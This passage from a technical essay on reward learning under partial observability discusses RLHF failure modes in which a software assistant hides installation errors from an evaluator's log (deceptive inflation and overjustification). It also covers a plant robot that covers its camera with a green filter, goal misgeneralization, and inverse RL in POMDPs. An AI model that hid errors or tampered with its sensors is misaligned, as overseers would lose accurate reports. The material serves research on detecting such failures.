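The theorem covers only deterministic observations, so it excludes cameras that make random errors, like the plant robot's. If one policy is truly optimal but not optimal for RLHF, and another is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first. This follows because a policy's average apparent return minus its average true return equals E⁺ − E⁻. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so its E⁺ − E⁻ is larger, which requires a higher E⁺,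 a lower E⁻ or both.

### Hidden error messages

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a software assistant that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on its chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can stop after installing the drivers, install CUDA normally, or install it with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log.

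The true return is 1 for stopping, 11 for a successful CUDA installation and −4 for a failed one. If the assistant hides the failure, the return is −4 − r, where r is an extra penalty for hiding it. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure probability p_H, this log has an apparent return of

(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

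Hiding errors looks better than logging them when this is above −4, that is, when p_H < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6 (about 0.83). The table gives average returns for two cases with r = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and p_H is 0.5. In the second, the installation succeeds one time in ten and p_H is 0.9.

| After installing the drivers | True return, first case | Apparent return, first case | True return, second case | Apparent return, second case |
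|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the best policy is to install CUDA and log errors, but RLHF favours hiding them. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the policy that hides errors by 1.5 on average. In the second case, the assistant should stop, but a suspicious evaluator would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore favours attempting an installation that fails nine times out of ten and logging the failure openly. This is overjustification, because the evaluator's underestimate falls from 5.4 to 0 and the true return falls from 1 to −2.5. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated evaluator's choices, standard RLHF made both mistakes.

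Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. Across these two cases and two similar ones about installing NumPy, a Python library, this produced the truly optimal policy in all but the first case, where the assistant still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages, so the evaluator's choices determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function can fit all those choices while greatly overvaluing success with error messages turned off, as long as it undervalues ordinary success enough to keep the average the same. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

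Real evaluators are unlikely to reason this systematically. Lang and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that people calculate expected returns, and that in complex environments people form beliefs about a few features rather than the entire state. Their results also describe only the policy that RLHF favours, so they don't establish the goal behind it. An assistant may hide errors because it wants a clean log or, as Turner's objection allows, because training reinforced the habit.

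### What could tip training towards one goal

Training may favour whichever goal is simpler to represent. Cohen relies on this idea when he says that a chess program would ignore the proximal model. He expects the simpler goal's advantage to disappear for agents whose work requires them to understand cameras and computers, because the proximal model then adds little to what they already represent. An interviewer suggests putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times in training, to show the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the designer would need to mark those rewards as wrong, such as by pressing a button, and that the proximal model could add an exception for when the button is pressed. Enough exceptions might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like someone to find out whether that is feasible.

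For the plant robot, simplicity could favour either goal. The robot can read greenness directly from the image, while judging wetness also requires it to remember what it did. But a robot that already tracks wetness to decide when to water could use the same representation for its goal. This is conjecture, as is Cohen's claim about chess, because neither rests on a measurement of which goal is simpler for a network.

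*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives experimental evidence on how often a proxy goal and the true goal need to call for different behaviour in training for agents to learn the true one. The two goals called for the same behaviour in most training levels, but a small share of "distinguishing" levels rewarded only the true goal. In the Cheese in the Corner task, agents trained on randomly sampled levels still learned the proxy when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. With the same 1 per cent, agents learned the true goal if the training method chose levels with high regret, where the agent's score fell far short of the best possible score. In most of the experiments, this method picked distinguishing levels much more often than random sampling did.

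The plant robot example suggests why rare cases have so little effect. Suppose the designer scores the robot by its soil and makes the filter available in 1 per cent of training runs. A robot that fits the filter whenever it is available scores 0.8 lower than the best policy after a brown image and 0.1 lower after a green one. The average loss is 0.45 in runs with a filter but only 0.0045 over all runs. Choosing runs with high regret would include the filter more often and make the loss easier to notice.

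However, the reward in those runs has to depend on the soil. If the designer scored the robot by the image, more runs with a filter would teach it to use the filter. In the cheese experiment, unlike in the plant example, the training reward always followed the true goal, even on levels where the proxy failed.

It also matters whether the agent can affect the sensor during training. Africa and Ting tested this in language models that graded their own work. They kept the self-evaluation the same across conditions and varied only whether it controlled the reward. The models inflated their grades when it did. This is evidence that control over the reward signal changes behaviour, but it does not show what goal the models had.

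If the plant robot can reach the filter in training and tries it often enough, it will learn to fit the filter if its score is based on the image, or to leave the filter alone if its score is based on the soil. Keeping the filter out of reach prevents tampering during training, but the robot then learns the same behaviour under either score.

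## Inferring a world-state reward from an agent that cannot see the state

An observer who knows nothing about the robot's training can still watch what it does and ask which reward would make that behaviour optimal. Choi and Kim worked out how to do this for agents that act on beliefs. Their observer knows everything in the POMDP except the reward, including the transition function, the observation function and the initial belief. The observer also has a record of the behaviour of the agent, called the expert in the IRL literature, and assumes that the agent acts optimally.

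The record may be the expert's whole policy, written as a finite-state controller, or only its trajectories of actions and observations. Each node in the controller specifies an action and has an arrow to the next node for each possible observation. The plant robot needs two nodes, "water" and "do nothing", and the first image determines which one it enters. An observer can have the full policy without knowing the reward. For example, engineers may have written the rules of a telephone dialogue system by hand without stating what the rules were supposed to maximise.

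### Linear constraints on the reward

A controller's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon the agent takes that action in that state. For a node n with action a, the value in state s is

V(n, s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ Σₒ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) V(n′, s′)

where n′ is the node that observation o leads to. The value at a belief b is the average Σₛ b(s) V(n, s). The weights on the rewards depend on the controller and the environment but not on R, so the value is linear in R. If the expert is optimal, its value is at least as high as that of any rival policy, and each such comparison gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

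Suppose the plant robot has no filter or probe, and the observer sees it water after a brown image and do nothing after a green one. The observer knows that watering costs 0.2 and wants to find w, the reward for wet soil. The two choices give two inequalities:

- after brown, w − 0.2 ≥ 0.1w, so w is at least about 0.22;
- after green, 0.9w ≥ w − 0.2, so w is at most 2.

Any w in this range explains the behaviour.

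### Choosing the rival policies

This example has only two actions and one decision, but a POMDP usually has infinitely many policies, because a controller can have any number of nodes. The inequalities should also hold at infinitely many beliefs. Choi and Kim check the inequalities only at beliefs that the expert reaches, and only against policies that depart from the expert's controller for one step and then return to it. They generate these policies in three ways. In the formulas, N is the number of nodes, A the number of actions and Z the number of observations.

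- **One-step deviations.** For each node, the algorithm tries every action with every possible set of arrows. This gives N · A · Nᶻ rivals.
- **Dynamic-programming update.** The algorithm builds the A · Nᶻ possible new nodes once and compares each existing node with all of them. A classical theorem supports this choice: if a controller is not optimal, the update improves its value at some belief and lowers it at none.
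- **Witness theorem.** Kaelbling and colleagues proved that if a set of useful plans starting with the same action is incomplete, changing what one of them does after a single observation reveals a plan that is missing. The algorithm therefore changes one arrow at a time, which gives at most N² · Z rivals if the expert uses every action.

A controller with two nodes, two actions and two observations has 16, 8 and 4 rivals respectively. The difference grows quickly in Choi and Kim's test problems:

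| Problem | One-step deviations | Dynamic-programming update | Witness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell corridor | 54 | 18 | 12 |
| Tiger | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 |
| Rock Sample | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |
| Heaven/Hell | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |

Heaven/Hell has 11 possible observations, and the first two counts grow exponentially with the number of observations. Only the witness-theorem approach solved the problem, in about six seconds. On the other problems, all three approaches found the same reward.

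The inequalities are necessary but not sufficient. A reward can satisfy all of them and still make some untested policy better than the expert's.

### Choosing one reward

To select one of the many rewards that fit, Choi and Kim adapt a rule from Ng and Russell's work on MDPs in 2000. They maximise

(sum of the expert's margins over its rivals) − λ Σ |R(s, a)|

subject to the inequalities and a cap on the size of each reward. The first term favours rewards under which the expert clearly beats its rivals. The second favours sparse rewards, with few entries other than zero, and λ sets its weight. Everything is linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the answer.

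For the plant robot, the margins are 0.9w − 0.2 after brown and 0.2 − 0.1w after green, which add up to 0.8w. With a small λ, the rule therefore picks the largest w allowed, which is 2 or the cap, whichever is lower. A large λ would push w down to 0.22, which fits the robot's behaviour equally well.

In Tiger, a standard test problem, an agent stands in front of two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a prize. Listening reveals the tiger's side with probability 0.85. The best policy is to listen until one side has two more reports than the other, and then open the opposite door. Choi and Kim compare three rewards for this problem:

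| Reward | Listening | Prize door | Tiger door | Distance from the true reward | True value of its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Learned | −1 | 5.68 | −100 | 6.10 | 1.93 |
| Comparison | 3.05 | 10 | −100 | 5.73 | 1.02 |

The algorithm gave listening a reward of 0, and Choi and Kim rescaled the learned rewards so that listening has a reward of −1, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The learned reward values the prize at 5.68 instead of 10 but still produces the expert's policy exactly. After two matching reports, the agent is 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, so opening the other door has a positive expected reward with either value. The comparison reward is numerically closer to the true one but leads to a worse policy. Choi and Kim therefore judge a learned reward by how well its best policy does under the true reward.

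By that standard, the learned reward was perfect in four of the five problems, but it did not always describe the same goal as the true reward. In the four-cell corridor from the first section, the agent's true reward comes from being at the goal, whichever way it then moves. The expert always happened to move left from there, so the learned reward was positive for moving left and zero for moving right.

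In Heaven/Hell, two end points look alike, but one gives a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1. A priest elsewhere on the map can tell the agent which is which, so the expert visits the priest first and then walks to heaven. The learned reward gives 1 for each move along this route. It reproduces the expert's behaviour, but it rewards the walk to the priest for its own sake. If the agent already knew where heaven was, the learned reward would still reward steps along the detour, even though the true reward would give the agent no reason to take it.

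The failure came on Rock Sample, where a rover with a noisy sensor has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. Under the true reward, the expert's policy is worth 21.11 and the best policy for the learned reward is worth 13.42 less. The two policies are equally good under the learned reward, so that reward does make the expert's policy optimal. Choi and Kim suspect that the problem was the rule for choosing among candidate rewards.

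### Working from trajectories

An observer rarely has the expert's controller. With only a record of actions and observations, Choi and Kim first reconstruct the expert's beliefs with Bayes' rule, which assumes that the expert's model of its sensors is correct. They then write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = Σᵢ αᵢ φᵢ(s, a), and search for the weights in a loop:

1. Guess a set of weights and solve the POMDP for the best policy under them.
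2. Add that policy to the list of rivals.
3. Choose new weights that make the expert look as good as possible compared with every rival so far.
4. Stop when the latest policy performs like the expert.

One of the three versions of this loop compares the values of policies. The other two compare feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that a policy accumulates, and find the weights differently, one by quadratic optimisation and the other by a simpler projection. If two policies have similar feature expectations, they have similar values under any weights of limited size. The reverse does not hold, because badly wrong weights can give very different policies similar values.

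With 2,000 trajectories and about a dozen features chosen to match the true reward's structure, all three versions did well on Rock Sample, scoring between 20.05 and 20.84 under the true reward. Choi and Kim then used a separate feature for each of 1,024 combinations of state and action. The version that compares values fell to −26.42, while the other two reached 17.83 and 19.05. The good results therefore relied partly on a prior guess about what the reward might depend on. The loop was also slow, taking more than eight hours in the worst case, and on average almost 80 per cent of the time was spent solving POMDPs for intermediate guesses.

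### Imperfect experts and larger problems

Margin methods are a poor fit for experts who make mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount, while real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. A common alternative is the maximum-entropy principle, which Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* as choosing the most random distribution of behaviour among those that earn at least the required total reward. This avoids assuming more about the expert's behaviour than the demonstrations show.

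Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, apply a version of this principle to POMDPs. They measure randomness by causal entropy, which conditions each action only on what has already happened:

H = Σₜ γᵗ E[−log P(aₜ | sₜ)]

Let R_θ(σ) be the expected total reward of a policy σ under reward weights θ, and let R̄_θ be the expert's average total, computed from its beliefs. The algorithm looks for

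min over θ of max over σ of H(σ) + R_θ(σ) − R̄_θ

The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current weights and changing the weights to favour features that the expert accumulates more of than the policy. In the plant example without a filter, the expert leaves the soil wet with probability 1 after a brown image and 0.9 after a green one, or 0.95 on average. A policy that waters at random half the time leaves it wet with probability 0.75. Both water equally often, so the adjustment raises only the weight on wet soil.

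Finding the policy is the hard step because the agent's choices can depend on the hidden state only through its observations. This makes the optimisation nonconvex, so a solver may return a solution that is only locally optimal. Djeumou and colleagues instead solve a series of linear approximations, each restricted to policies near the previous one, and keep a new policy only if it does better on the original problem.

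The observer could also add rules about the task in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. In a maze with traps, the rule was to avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9. Sometimes the expert could see the whole maze while the learner saw only nearby walls. Without the rule, this mismatch lowered the reward by 57 per cent for a learner with no memory and by 18 per cent for one with some memory. Adding the rule almost eliminated this loss.

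These rules help the learner perform well, but they are weaker evidence about what the expert wants. In a simulated village, a person drove a robot to a destination ten times and often crossed gravel, even though the reward used as the standard penalised gravel heavily. The learner avoided gravel only when it had a rule against driving on it, which supplied a preference that the demonstrations did not show clearly. Similarly, an observer who gave the plant robot's learner the rule "keep the soil wet" would have assumed much of the answer.

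Choi and Kim's largest problem had 129 states. Djeumou and colleagues found a policy for a pursuit game with 36,361 states, where SARSOP, a widely used POMDP solver, found none within an hour. On the small maze, SARSOP was faster and found a slightly better policy. These comparisons tested only the planning step, with the reward already known. The robot experiment, which did infer a reward, had 3,350 states. In all cases, the algorithm needed the exact transition and observation functions.

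More recent work relaxes this requirement in particular settings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies agents that gather evidence and must decide when to stop. Its algorithms work without the probability of each observation in each state and without solving a POMDP, but they cover only this type of problem. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses a learned, possibly inaccurate model of the environment and comparisons between pairs of trajectories. It bounds the error in the reward estimate that arises when inaccuracies in the model distort the reconstructed beliefs. Neither paper provides a general method for large POMDPs with unknown sensors.

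### A reward for green images, described in terms of states

These methods nearly always infer a reward defined on states and actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both include this in their definitions of IRL. The POMDP methods use beliefs only to compute the expected value of such a reward. More flexible rewards often still depend on the state. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) recovers rewards that depend on the order of past events, such as collecting a parcel before delivering it, but those events are facts about the state.

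*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) is an exception. Its learned reward depends on the current observation and on the state of a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far. On tasks such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office, this method succeeded, while a maximum-entropy method that used only observations failed. The paper was about learning sequential tasks, so it did not test whether the expert cared about its observations or about the world. The learned reward is also broader than an observation reward because the automaton gives it a memory. For example, it could reward a green image only if the robot had not fitted the filter.

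Suppose the plant robot values green images. Without a filter, it acts like the robot that values wet soil, so the observer gets the same two inequalities and again concludes that wet soil is worth between 0.22 and 2. The average wetness and amount of watering used in the maximum-entropy method are also the same. With either method, the observer concludes that the robot values wet soil, because wet soil is the state that usually produces a green image.

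When the robot has a filter, it fits the filter after either image. A reward for wet soil alone cannot explain this, because fitting the filter reduces the reward by 0.1 and does nothing to the soil. An observer who allowed only such rewards would find that the inequalities had no solution. But R(s, a) can also include a bonus for fitting the filter. The robot's behaviour is then optimal if the bonus is at least 0.8 when wet soil is worth 1, or at least 0.1 when wet soil is worth nothing. The observer would then describe a robot that likes fitting filters, much as the learned reward in Heaven/Hell describes an agent that likes walking to the priest.

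The observer could instead drop the bonus, include the filter's position in the hidden state and reward each state by its chance of producing a green image. Like any observation reward rewritten in terms of states, this would match the robot's behavior only while the sensor stays the same. If someone replaced the green filter with clear glass, the robot would go back to watering after brown images, because the glass would not make them green. A learned reward for having something over the lens would instead predict that the robot still puts the glass there.

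An observer could avoid this error by including r(o) among the candidates, since a policy's value is linear in r(o) too. Let g be the reward for a green image. The robot's behaviour requires g to be between about 0.28 and 2.5 without the filter, and at least 0.56 with it. Any g from 0.56 to about 2.5 therefore explains both behaviours without a bonus for the filter.

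## Telling a mistaken belief from a goal about appearances

A reward for green images explains why the robot fits the filter, if the robot knows what the filter does. But the robot may instead value wet soil and wrongly believe that the filter wets it. Choi and Kim's methods exclude this explanation because they assume that the agent's model of its environment is correct.

Suppose the robot has just seen a brown image, and let q be the probability it assigns to the soil being wet after it fits the filter. If the robot is rewarded for wet soil, fitting the filter has an expected value of q − 0.1 and watering has an expected value of 0.8, so the robot prefers the filter when q exceeds 0.9. A robot with accurate beliefs has a q of 0.1, so it waters.

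If wet soil is worth exactly 1, the mistaken robot has no reason to fit the filter after a green image, because doing nothing is worth 0.9 and the filter can be worth no more than that. The robot that values green images fits it even then. An observer who knew that wet soil was worth 1 could use this difference to tell the two apart, but the robot's behaviour when no filter is available is consistent with any value from about 0.22 to 2. If wet soil is worth 1.5 and the mistaken robot is certain that the filter wets it, then after a green image the filter is worth 1.4 and doing nothing is worth 1.35. That robot acts exactly like the one that values green images, whether or not a filter is available.

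### Correcting the belief

The observer can tell the two explanations apart by letting the robot learn what the filter does. After each run, someone measures the soil and gives the robot the result. The mistaken robot learns that the soil stayed dry, lowers q and goes back to watering after brown images. The robot that values green images learns this too but keeps using the filter, because the image was still green.

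If the robot switches to watering, that is fairly strong evidence that it values wet soil. If it doesn't switch, the result is harder to interpret, because the robot may not have changed its mind yet. Suppose the robot values wet soil at 1 and estimates q from 20 remembered cases, in 19 of which the filter seemed to work, so q is 0.95. One dry result lowers q to 19/21, or about 0.905, and the robot still fits the filter. A second lowers it to 19/22, or about 0.86, and the robot waters. A robot that started out completely certain, or that didn't trust the measurements, might never switch.

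### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

An observer who cannot run this experiment can still compare explanations, as long as each one pairs a reward with a belief. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each pair a prior probability.
2. Work out how an agent with that belief and that reward would plan.
3. Calculate how probable the observed actions are for such an agent, usually by assuming that it is Boltzmann-rational.
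4. Multiply this likelihood by the prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

For an initial belief b₀, a reward R and actions a₁ to a_T, this gives

P(b₀, R | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(b₀, R) · Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ, R)

Each later belief bₜ comes from updating b₀ on what the agent has seen by then.

The table applies this to a plant robot that fits the filter after a brown image. The priors are illustrative, wet soil is worth 1, and the Boltzmann constant is 10. The last column shows what happens if the robot then learns that the soil stayed dry and waters after the next brown image. It assumes one measurement fully corrects a mistaken belief.

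| Reward and initial belief | Prior | Chance of fitting the filter | Probability after it fits the filter | Probability after it then waters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet soil, knows the filter does not wet it | 0.6 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wet soil, certain the filter wets it | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Green images, knows what the filter does | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Fitting the filter all but eliminates the first explanation and barely separates the other two. The switch to watering does most of the work.

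The Boltzmann assumption treats some of the agent's choices as errors. As the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts, economists who estimate preferences from behaviour instead assume that the person sees something the researcher does not, so a choice that is optimal for the person looks random to the researcher. Under a standard assumption about these hidden influences, both explanations give the same formula for the choice probabilities. To an observer who could not see its images, a plant robot without a filter would likewise seem to water about half the time for no visible reason.

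### The food-truck experiments

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) used this calculation to model how people infer each other's mental states. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two spots where they can park. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck.

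People who watch this conclude that he likes the Mexican truck best, although it never appears, and that he probably expected to find it behind the building. As with the soil measurement, the student learns a fact halfway through, and his next move shows what he was hoping for.

The model represents the student as a POMDP planner. The hidden state is which truck is in which spot, and he observes whatever is in his line of sight. Each step gives a reward of −1, and eating at a truck gives a reward that depends on how much he likes that truck. The observer in the model considers a grid of possible rewards and initial beliefs, and solves the planning problem for each reward.

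Sixteen people watched animations of such walks. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the hidden spot. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues later reported a fuller analysis in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), using more of the scenarios and different rival models. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

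| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student never updates his belief | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's movement only | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The two papers describe the same design and the same make-up of participants, so the second set of figures is probably not an independent replication. Much of the high correlation for desires also comes from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the full model's predictions were almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of desires.

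Simple movement cues predicted people's judgments about beliefs as well as the full model did, but they needed ten fitted weights, and most of their predictions fell into two clusters. They did worse in another experiment, where 176 participants knew which of three food carts a person preferred and inferred the carts' locations from the person's path. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' answers, compared with 0.61 for the movement cues.

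All these figures measure agreement with human judgements. The students were animations with no desires, so nobody could check whether the judgements were true. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others plan rationally even when they do not.

### Agents with the wrong model of the task

The student may be wrong about where the trucks are, but he knows how walking works, whereas the mistaken robot is wrong about what one of its actions does. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) address this second kind of error in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* They treat apparently poor actions as sensible given the agent's wrong model of the dynamics, and estimate that model from the agent's behaviour.

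Wu, Kwon and colleagues (*Rational thoughts in neural codes*, 2020) infer an agent's reward and internal model together, using a method called inverse rational control. They assume that the agent chooses the best actions according to its own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, describes it in an interview (Cashin-Garbutt, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, 2021) as taking a family of artificial agents, each suited to a different world, giving them all the animal's task, and asking which one behaves most like the animal.

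*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extended the method to continuous movement, and a 2020 paper with the same title by Kwon, Schrater and colleagues developed it further. In their test task, which comes from neuroscience experiments, a "firefly" blinks briefly in a virtual landscape, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close to where the firefly was. No landmarks show the agent its position, so it has to estimate how far it has moved from how the ground's texture flows past.

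A set of parameters θ describes the agent's reward, its model of its own movement and the noise in its senses. The real task has its own parameters, which the observer knows. Kwon and colleagues first train a single network to act well for any θ by giving it θ as an input and changing the value in every training episode. They then look for the θ that best explains a recorded agent's behavior, without having to solve a new planning problem for each guess.

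The observer sees the agent's true positions and actions, but not its noisy observations. The algorithm therefore samples 50 plausible sequences of observations, computes the beliefs that each would produce, and adjusts θ to increase the total over samples and steps of

ln O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)

The first term is higher when the sampled observation is plausible given the true state. The second is higher when the agent's action is likely given the belief it would have had. The algorithm then draws new samples with the improved θ and repeats.

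The estimates came close to the true parameters of simulated agents when the records covered 500 fireflies, at about 5 to 15 steps each. Daptardar and colleagues, who used only the most likely observation at each step, also recovered the parameters to within the error expected from limited data. These tests show that the algorithm can recover an agent's parameters when the agent plans optimally under some θ in the family. Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to real data would not show that the agent belongs to the family.

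Beliefs about sensors cause the same difficulty as beliefs about actions. If the plant robot waters after a green image, it may think the camera is less than 80 per cent accurate, or its penalty for watering may be lower than the observer assumed, below 0.1. Straub and colleagues (2023) work on separating these two factors, perceptual uncertainty and behavioural costs. To tell them apart here, the observer could convince the robot, without using the camera, that the soil is wet with probability 0.85. Doing nothing is then worth 0.85. A robot with the usual penalty of 0.2 leaves the plant alone, while one with a penalty of only 0.05 waters it.

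### Where the inference breaks

Different combinations of belief and reward can explain the same action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum give the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought that it was open, or he may have been almost sure that it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try. If the walk has a utility of −5, a 50 per cent chance of a book with a utility of 11 justifies it, and so does a 5 per cent chance of a book with a utility of 110. Context can help distinguish the explanations. The second is more likely if he goes at midnight, and if he is already carrying a book that is due the next day, he may only want to use the drop box.

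Assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate removes much of this freedom. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, did so in the Tiger problem from the previous section. Their learner did not know how reliable listening was, how likely the tiger was to be on each side, or how bad it was to meet the tiger. It assumed that the expert knew all of this. Each hypothesis therefore had to explain both the expert's actions and the sounds that the environment actually produced:

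P(actions and observations | θ) = P(actions | θ, observations) · P(observations | θ, actions)

From 100 steps of demonstration, the typical error in the estimated probability of hearing a left-hand tiger correctly was about 0.05, against 0.15 to 0.19 for methods that ignored the expert's reasoning. The reward was harder to recover. Its true value was −100, and the estimates were on average 14 to 18 too mild, pulled towards the learner's initial guess of −50. The learner's resulting policies were still nearly as good as the expert's. But the method assumes that the agent correctly understands how the environment responds, which rules out the mistaken plant robot from the start. If the agent may be wrong, the learner can no longer infer what it expected from the environment's real responses.

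Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, point to a "no free lunch" result that an observer can learn nothing useful about an agent's goals or beliefs from behaviour alone without assuming something about how the agent turns them into actions. They propose that the observer fix some parts of the model, such as the reward, and estimate others, such as a bias in how the agent updates its beliefs. The estimates then depend on what the observer fixed. If the observer assumes that the plant robot's reward is wet soil, they will always find a strange belief about the filter, whereas assuming accurate beliefs will always lead them to a strange reward.

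Leaving out the right hypothesis can also produce misplaced confidence. If the earlier table did not include the hypothesis that the robot was mistaken, the same single action would make the observer 99.9 per cent sure that the robot valued green images. The observer could not detect the omission from the calculation, because the remaining explanation fits the action well.

This is a serious obstacle to using the method on trained networks, because nobody has listed their possible misconceptions. According to Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, most research on machine theory of mind tries to explain people to machines, not the reverse. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* is one of the few exceptions. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a network optimises from the activity of its neurons, then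 predicts how that activity will change when something disturbs the network.

The closest match comes from work on inverse rational control. Pitkow and his co-authors trained an artificial network on a version of a common foraging task, inferred its internal model and beliefs from its behaviour, and then located the neural activity that represented those beliefs. Because they had chosen the task, they could write down a suitable family of models. For a network trained on many tasks, someone would first have to work out which beliefs and rewards to include in the models.

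## When no behaviour can separate the hypotheses

Even an observer who has listed every belief and reward the robot might have can be left with two rewards that predict exactly the same behaviour. Every POMDP has such a pair. Take any world-state reward R(s) and average it over the agent's belief to get a reward on histories:

r(h) = E[R(s) | h] = Σₛ b_h(s) R(s)

Here b_h is the agent's belief after history h. Baisero and Amato (2021) define a history reward this way in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*. The plant robot could compute r(h) from its own record of actions and images. As long as the environment stays fixed, nothing the robot does can reveal whether it pursues r(h) or R(s).

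### Why every policy earns the same

The proof has four steps.

1. A policy π chooses actions from the history alone. If wet soil and dry soil come with the same history, the policy treats them alike.
2. The probability of history h occurring together with state s is therefore a product of two factors. One comes from the policy's action probabilities and the other from the environment. The policy's factor is the same for every s, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the product into a belief. Every policy that can produce h leads to the same b_h.
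3. Grouping everything that can happen by step t according to its history gives E_π[R(sₜ)] = Σ_h P_π(h) Σₛ b_h(s) R(s) = Σ_h P_π(h) r(h) = E_π[r(hₜ)].
4. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up the steps gives the expected return, which is the same under R(s) and r(h) for every policy.

The argument also holds from any history onwards, so each available action has the same value under both rewards. An optimal agent therefore makes the same choices under either reward, and a Boltzmann-rational agent makes the same mistakes with the same probabilities. This is true even if the agent's model is wrong, provided that r(h) uses the same wrong model.

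The table shows r(h) for the plant robot after a brown first image, before costs.

| Action | Second image | Chance of that image | r(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Green | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | Brown | 0.82 | 0.012 |
| Water the plant | Green | 0.9 | 1 |
| Water the plant | Brown | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fit the filter | Green | 1 | 0.1 |

The average reward over the images is 0.1 for doing nothing, 1 for watering and 0.1 for using the filter. Subtracting costs leaves 0.1, 0.8 and 0, the same values as under the wet-soil reward. The reward for the green image is 0.5, 1 or 0.1 depending on what the robot did before it, so r(h) is not an observation reward.

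The proof assumes that the agent cares only about expected reward. After a brown image and the filter, the wet-soil reward is 1 with probability 0.1, while the history reward is 0.1 for certain. A risk-averse robot would treat these differently. The proof also relies on the convention that the agent does not observe its rewards.

The environment has to stay fixed because the belief b_h depends on the camera. Suppose someone swaps in a camera with reversed colours and the robot knows this. A robot that values wet soil now waters after a green image, while one that keeps the old table for r(h) still waters after a brown image. If the second robot recalculates r(h) for the new camera, the two rewards match again. A reward on histories can therefore lead to different behaviour from R(s) only if it stays the same when the sensor changes.

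### Rewards on a single image

Sometimes even a reward on the current image alone can match a world-state reward exactly. To see when, write the observation function as a matrix O, with a row for each state and a column for each image. For the plant robot without a filter, it is

| Soil | Green | Brown | Reward to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

In state s, an observation reward r averages Σₒ O(s, o) r(o). With r and R as column vectors, this average equals R in every state if O r = R. A solution r exists exactly when R lies in the column space of O, meaning that R is a weighted sum of O's columns. If the observation function also depends on the last action, O needs a row for each pair of action and resulting state.

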